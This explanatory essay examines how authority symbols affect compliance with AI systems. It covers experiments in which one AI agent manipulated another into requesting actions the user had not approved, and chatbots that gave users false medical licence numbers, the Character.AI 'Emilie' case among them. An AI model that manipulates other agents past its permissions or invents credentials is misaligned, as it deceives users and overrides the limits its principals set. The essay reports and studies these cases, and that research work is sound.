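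Kumar and Chopra also looked inside the models. As a model reads text, it represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged how this list changes when a source endorses an answer, which gives a direction v of length 1. They could then subtract from h whatever part of it lay along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v measures how far the list points in the direction v. In the model Qwen3.5, this subtraction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Subtracting a direction derived from users' claims instead cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42. Results were similar in two other models. Training a model not to defer to users who claim expertise may therefore leave it almost as likely as before to accept a false source.

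It is often sensible for a model or a person to trust a source over memory. A museum, for example, may have changed its opening hours since the model was trained. The nurses who assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe reasoned in much the same way. But anyone can write the word "verified", and the models had no way to check whether it was true.

Claiming an official role had no visible effect in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026). One AI agent prepared a short brief, and another, which was trying to mislead it, asked for things that its user hadn't approved. The study ran 60 matched pairs of trials, and the misleading agent claimed an official role in only one trial of each pair.

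The recipient model never marked unsupported facts as verified, with or without the claim of authority. In a second test, it requested the forbidden action in every trial, with or without the claim. Neither result shows that the model was immune to authority. The first test gave it no reason to mark the facts as verified, and in the second, the rate of forbidden requests was already 100% without the claim, so a title could not raise it.

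The recipient had agreed to help prepare the brief. When the other agent reminded it of that agreement as a reason to go further, unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 trials (43.3 per cent) to 58 of 60 (96.7 per cent), although the agreement and the permissions were the same in both versions. The restaurant caller used a similar tactic when he built each demand on the last, but the similar result doesn't mean that the model felt pressure to be consistent.

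Every agent in these trials had an authenticated identity, but this did not establish what it was entitled to request. Violations rose from 48 to 76 per cent of trials when the recipient was shown where each claim had come from. Telling the recipient to check the evidence and the limits of the permission, and giving it the results of such checks, reduced the rate to 15 per cent. Separate software blocked any action the user had not permitted, whatever the recipient requested. The trials tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and larger models may behave differently.

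Labels can also make a group more influential. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models on questions they had already answered correctly on their own, this time after showing them the answers of seven supposed peers. The peers were scripted and all gave the same wrong answer, except in the last row of the table, where one was right. Some peers were labeled as certified safe, which had nothing to do with whether they knew the answer.

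| What the model read about its peers | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No labels | 13.3% |
| The peers lacked the safety credential | 6.2% |
| The peers held the credential | 19.6% |
| The peers held it, and so did the model | 23.5% |
| As above, but one peer without the credential gave the right answer | 35.8% |

The 23.5 per cent figure appears to come from trials in which the model was told that it also held the credential, so it mixes the effect of the credential with that of belonging to the same group. The second and third rows give a fairer measure of the credential's effect, 13 points, because the model's own status went unmentioned in both.

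The strangest result is in the last row, where one correct peer without the credential made the models more likely to join the wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments with people, by contrast, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. When the peers had no labels, reasoning before answering halved the models' conformity, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Soffer and colleagues tested the credentials only on models that answered at once, so the credential's effect may also shrink when a model reasons first.

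### What a Bickman study with a machine would need

These laboratory tasks are better evidence about situations that resemble them, such as a robot tutor giving answers or a model reading search results, than about a stranger's request in daily life. Most of the human participants had agreed to take instructions before the machine spoke, and refusing a chore as a volunteer is easier than refusing someone who seems to be on official business. The models read a sentence or two and often answered with a single letter.

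A modern version of the guard-uniform experiment would need a person and a robot, each making the same request with and without the same badge. The quantity of interest is how much more the badge adds for the person:

(person with badge − person without) − (robot with badge − robot without)

Four uncertain rates enter this figure, so it takes a lot of people to measure. With four groups instead of two, the formula for the smallest difference that a mailing trial could reliably detect becomes

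2.8 × √(4 × 0.25/n)

or 2.8/√n. To detect a badge that adds 20 points less for a robot than for a person, the researchers would need 196 people in each group, or 784 in all. That is more than the four main experiments by Bickman and Bushman had between them, and many times more than any of the robot experiments that reported their numbers.

The robot should also appear in neutral markings, such as a delivery company's, to serve the same purpose as the milkman's uniform. It should make some requests that suit a guard and some that don't, and sometimes drive away before people can comply. Researchers would measure what people did and ask about trust only afterwards.

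Bickman's assistants always knew what they were wearing, which could have affected how they spoke. A robot or chatbot can deliver the same words in the same voice with or without a badge, provided that no hidden operator can adjust its replies. A chatbot trial would be easier to run than a robot trial. A clinic could send otherwise identical reminders with and without a truthful line stating that a doctor had reviewed the text, then count the appointments that patients in each group kept.

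Novelty would be harder to control. At the Harvard dormitories, word of the robot spread so quickly that the researchers ran short of students who hadn't heard of it, and some students came back with friends to see it. People may go along with a robot because it is a curiosity, and they could become less willing once robots are common. The study would have to be run where people already pass robots every day, or be repeated as people get used to them.

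## Authority symbols that deployed AI systems already show

Companies and public bodies already run AI systems that display authority symbols outside experiments. Any chatbot can produce symbols that need only text, such as a title, a licence number or a legal tone. Other symbols require someone to give the system a synthetic voice or face, access to an official account, or a robot body that can carry a badge.

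| What the system needs | Symbols | Documented use | What a recipient can check | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | Title, licence number, legal tone | Chatbots have given false medical licence numbers | The number, in the licensing board's register | No field trial with people; a note citing a "verified source" misled most AI models tested |
| Media | Voice, face, uniformed avatar, letterhead | Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faces | Whether the real person confirms the request on a number found independently | Individual losses, but no compliance rate |
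| Access to a channel | Official email domain, caller identity, verified account | Chatbots answer questions on official websites; human impostors have used hacked police accounts | The address or number, though a hacked account passes this check | Individual cases, but no compliance rate |
| A body | Badge or markings on a robot or vehicle | Police have put a marked robot on patrol | The operator's name, or a member of staff nearby | A delivery disguise got a robot through a locked door far more often, but no trial has isolated a badge |

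Fraud with synthetic media suggests that adding a face can make a written request more convincing. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said that the employee had been suspicious of the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, but put those doubts aside after the call. Because people ran the fraud and used AI to make the faces and voices, the case shows that synthetic media can help a human impostor, but not how often people would obey an AI system acting alone.

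Information from an official channel can be wrong even when the symbol of authority is genuine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had bought tickets after its website's chatbot gave the wrong rules for bereavement fares. Checking the web address would not have helped, because the chatbot belonged to the airline. To catch the error, the passenger would have had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website less than another.

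Robots in official markings are rarer. In September 2023 New York's police department began testing a wheeled security robot, the Knightscope K5, in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it within months. The department was entitled to put police markings on the robot, but the robot could not arrest anyone. An officer accompanied it, so passengers who behaved well near it may have been responding to the officer.

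### The licence number that "Emilie" gave

The best-documented false credential comes from Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued its owner, Character Technologies, for practising medicine without a licence. This was the state's first suit against a chatbot's owner over its medical content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

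The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched the site for "psychiatry". From many results, he chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

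When the investigator asked if it could assess whether medication might help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a British registration. Asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said that it was and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

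The character's description included the false title before the investigator typed anything, but the false claim to a Pennsylvania licence appeared only after he asked about it, when a truthful answer would have spoiled the role. A language model playing a doctor tends to supply the details doctors usually have, so it may have generated the licence number as part of the role, without any person intending to deceive anyone. A user who believes the number is misled whether or not anyone intended it. A follow-up release from the Shapiro Administration, the office of Pennsylvania's governor, quotes a description of the number as "really the authority to be able to issue that medical advice".

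Other sites have the same problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reports a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which looked for ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter used a ready-made doctor character where possible and otherwise wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

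The Replika character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it gave a false licence number on request. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Whether a chatbot makes the claim therefore seems to depend on how the company designs it, and one meant to stay in character is more likely to keep up a false credential. The test does not show how common such claims are in ordinary conversations, because the reporter set out to find them and asked for the licence numbers.

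### Display without evidence of compliance

Neither the investigation nor the newspaper test shows that anyone obeyed a chatbot because of its title. The investigator and the reporter were testing the systems and had no reason to follow the advice. Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026, but that figure does not show how many people were involved, how many had real symptoms, or how many did anything as a result. Some may have been writing fiction or testing the character.

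Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the state ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without proving that it has injured anyone. To measure the title's effect, a researcher would need a control group that got the same advice from a character without a title.

A separate lawsuit does allege that a person followed a chatbot's medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, sued OpenAI in 2026. Rosenthal says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

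Even if a court accepts all of this, we cannot tell from one user's history what a title adds. People may follow a chatbot because its advice sounds informed, in which case it would have expert power without showing any credential. Rosenthal's case would then be closer to the experiment in which a robot persuaded students by sounding certain than to the fake doctor's call to the nurses.

### The company's reply and the bankruptcy sale

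According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. The company argues that users cannot reasonably claim to have relied on a conversation after being told it was fiction.

The argument is persuasive for a user who chose Emilie to act out a scene, but less so for one with real symptoms. This is because the character's specific answer to the user's own question contradicts a general disclaimer that appears in every chat. People also miss printed notices, as some readers of the Census Bureau's draft letters did. Testing what Character.AI's users remember and believe after reading the disclaimer would provide better evidence than either side's assumptions about them.

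The company may also have a defence that does not depend on what users believed. Cohen, a lawyer quoted by TechTarget, expects it to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The law does not fit this case neatly because, although a user created Emilie, the company's own model produced the licence number.

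On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. US law generally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company but exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the bankruptcy does not by itself end Pennsylvania's case.

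Two days after the filing, a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court what they wanted from any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states want a buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys, and to stop misleading users about whether characters are human. Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) also mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Much of the later dispute concerned privacy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

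Character.ai announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform, and a Disney affiliate bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court will consider the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

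Existing adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, so characters that claim to be doctors could also pass to the buyer. An order against Character Technologies might then have little effect unless it also bound the buyer.

### Laws on claiming a credential, a human identity or an office

Pennsylvania applied an old licensing law to an AI impostor. Some newer laws written for AI forbid a system from implying that it holds a health licence, and others require the operator to disclose that the user is talking to software. Older laws against posing as an official can also apply to a person who uses AI to do it.

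| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Terms implying that an AI system, or whoever provides its advice, has a health licence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York S7263A | Liability of chatbot operators, which a notice that the chatbot is not human would not remove | Passed by the state Senate on 26 May 2026, then sent to the Assembly |
| California SB 243 | A notice that a companion chatbot is AI, where a reasonable person might think it human | In force since 1 January 2026 |
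| New York's AI companion law | A notice at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Application date of 2 August 2026 |
| US federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 912) | Pretending to be a federal officer and acting as one, or obtaining something of value in that role | In force |
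| FTC impersonation rule | Falsely posing as a government body or business in commerce | In force since April 2024 |

AB 489 extends California's existing bans on false health titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its advertising or functions. It also forbids terms suggesting that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can act on it. As under Pennsylvania's law, displaying the symbol is the offence, whether or not a patient follows the advice. A company might still dispute whether it "deploys" a character that one of its users created.

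Other states have restricted the service as well as the title. Dechert lists laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee that limit the use of AI to provide mental or behavioral health care. A ban on the service can apply to a chatbot that gives therapy without calling itself a therapist or claiming a licence, which would be legal under a ban on the title alone.

Disclosure rules tell users that a chatbot is not human, but a user who knows that Emilie is software can still believe the licence number, perhaps by assuming that it belongs to a doctor who supervises the service. New York's bill S7263A would address this gap by preventing operators from escaping liability just because they told users that the chatbot was not human. It provides for penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In Pennsylvania, the Shapiro Administration has proposed periodic reminders that the chatbot is not human, which would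 not by themselves tell users that a licence number is false.

Legislators wrote the laws against impersonating officials with human impostors in mind. Both the criminal law and the FTC's rule clearly apply to someone who sets up a chatbot to pose as a tax officer and collect payments. It is less clear whom prosecutors could charge if a model adopted an official title during a conversation, as Emilie did when it claimed a Pennsylvania licence, because the criminal offence depends on what a person pretended and did. Banning the claim itself and applying the ban to the developer or deployer, as AB 489 does, avoids some of this difficulty.

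### Compliance before the first report

An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, whereas Bickman's guard could stop only one pedestrian at a time. The harm the system can do therefore depends on how soon someone reports it as well as on how often people comply.

Suppose that each contact ends in compliance with probability p, in a report with probability r, or in nothing. Contacts that end in nothing can be ignored, because they change neither count. Among the rest, the chance that the next one is a compliance is p/(p + r), and the chance that it is a report is r/(p + r). The probability of exactly k compliances before the first report is therefore

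(p/(p + r))ᵏ × r/(p + r)

and the average of k works out at p/r. If 5 per cent of contacts end in compliance and 1 per cent in a report, an average of 5 people comply before anyone reports the system. The first report arrives, on average, with the hundredth contact.

The number of people who comply before the report varies widely around the average. With these rates, there is a 17 per cent chance that the report comes before anyone complies and a 16 per cent chance that at least 10 people comply first. The figures are illustrative, since field trials usually record compliance but rarely whether anyone raised the alarm.

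The formula assumes that p and r are the same for every contact, that one person's response does not affect another's, and that nobody both complies and reports. It also assumes that the first report ends the contacts at once. In practice, an authority may wait for several reports. If it acts only after ten, the expected number of compliances rises from 5 to 50.

The speed of the system does not appear in p/r, but it matters a great deal once a report takes time to have an effect. If the system makes c contacts a day and continues for D days after the first report, the expected total becomes

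p/r + pcD

If a person who makes 20 calls a day continues for two days after the first report, 2 more people comply, in addition to the original 5. A system that makes 10,000 contacts a day adds 1,000 in the same two days. With a human caller, earlier reports and a faster response to them might help about equally, but with the fast system nearly all the harm comes from the delay between the first report and the system being stopped.

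A convincing symbol can make people more likely to comply (probability p) and less likely to report the request (probability r). If a false licence number doubled p from 5 to 10 per cent and halved r from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the expected number of compliances before the first report would rise from 5 to 20. An experiment that measured only p would detect the doubling in compliance but miss the fall in reporting.

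Shared warnings have the opposite effect. In the office-key experiment, a warning reduced compliance by about two fifths. A similar reduction would lower p from 5 to 3 per cent, and if the warning also doubled r to 2 per cent, the ratio of p to r would fall to 1.5. But a warning prompted by the first report comes too late for people contacted before that report, and an operator can give the system a new name and story. If people do not recognise the new version, p and r may return to their old values.

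Pennsylvania has tried to influence both probabilities. The Shapiro Administration's announcement of the lawsuit lists a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting bots that pose as professionals, which should raise r. Its AI Literacy Toolkit might lower p, but people had accessed it only about 3,000 times when the lawsuit was announced. The investigator found Emilie by searching the site, so the case can't be used to estimate how often users report such characters. Many users may also see no reason to report a character they regard as fictional.

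Repeated exposure could raise or lower p. When a system contacts the same people again, those most ready to comply may already have done so, which leaves a more resistant group and a lower p. Experience may also teach people to recognise the trick. But someone who talks to a "doctor" every evening may come to trust it and follow advice that would have seemed strange on the first day. People who keep seeing doubtful credentials with no apparent harm may stop reporting them, which would lower r.

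Routine checks can improve both numbers. Suppose half of the people who would otherwise comply look up the licence number or call the institution first, and checking always exposes the false claim. Then p falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If half of those who discover the falsehood report it, r rises from 1 to 2.25 per cent, and the expected number of people who comply before the first report falls from 5 to about 1.1.

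The calculation depends on people remembering to check, which is harder under the kind of pressure that the false doctor and the restaurant caller applied. An institution can have its own systems check instead. If a pharmacy's software compared every prescriber's number with the state register, it would reject PS306189 however convincing Emilie had been.
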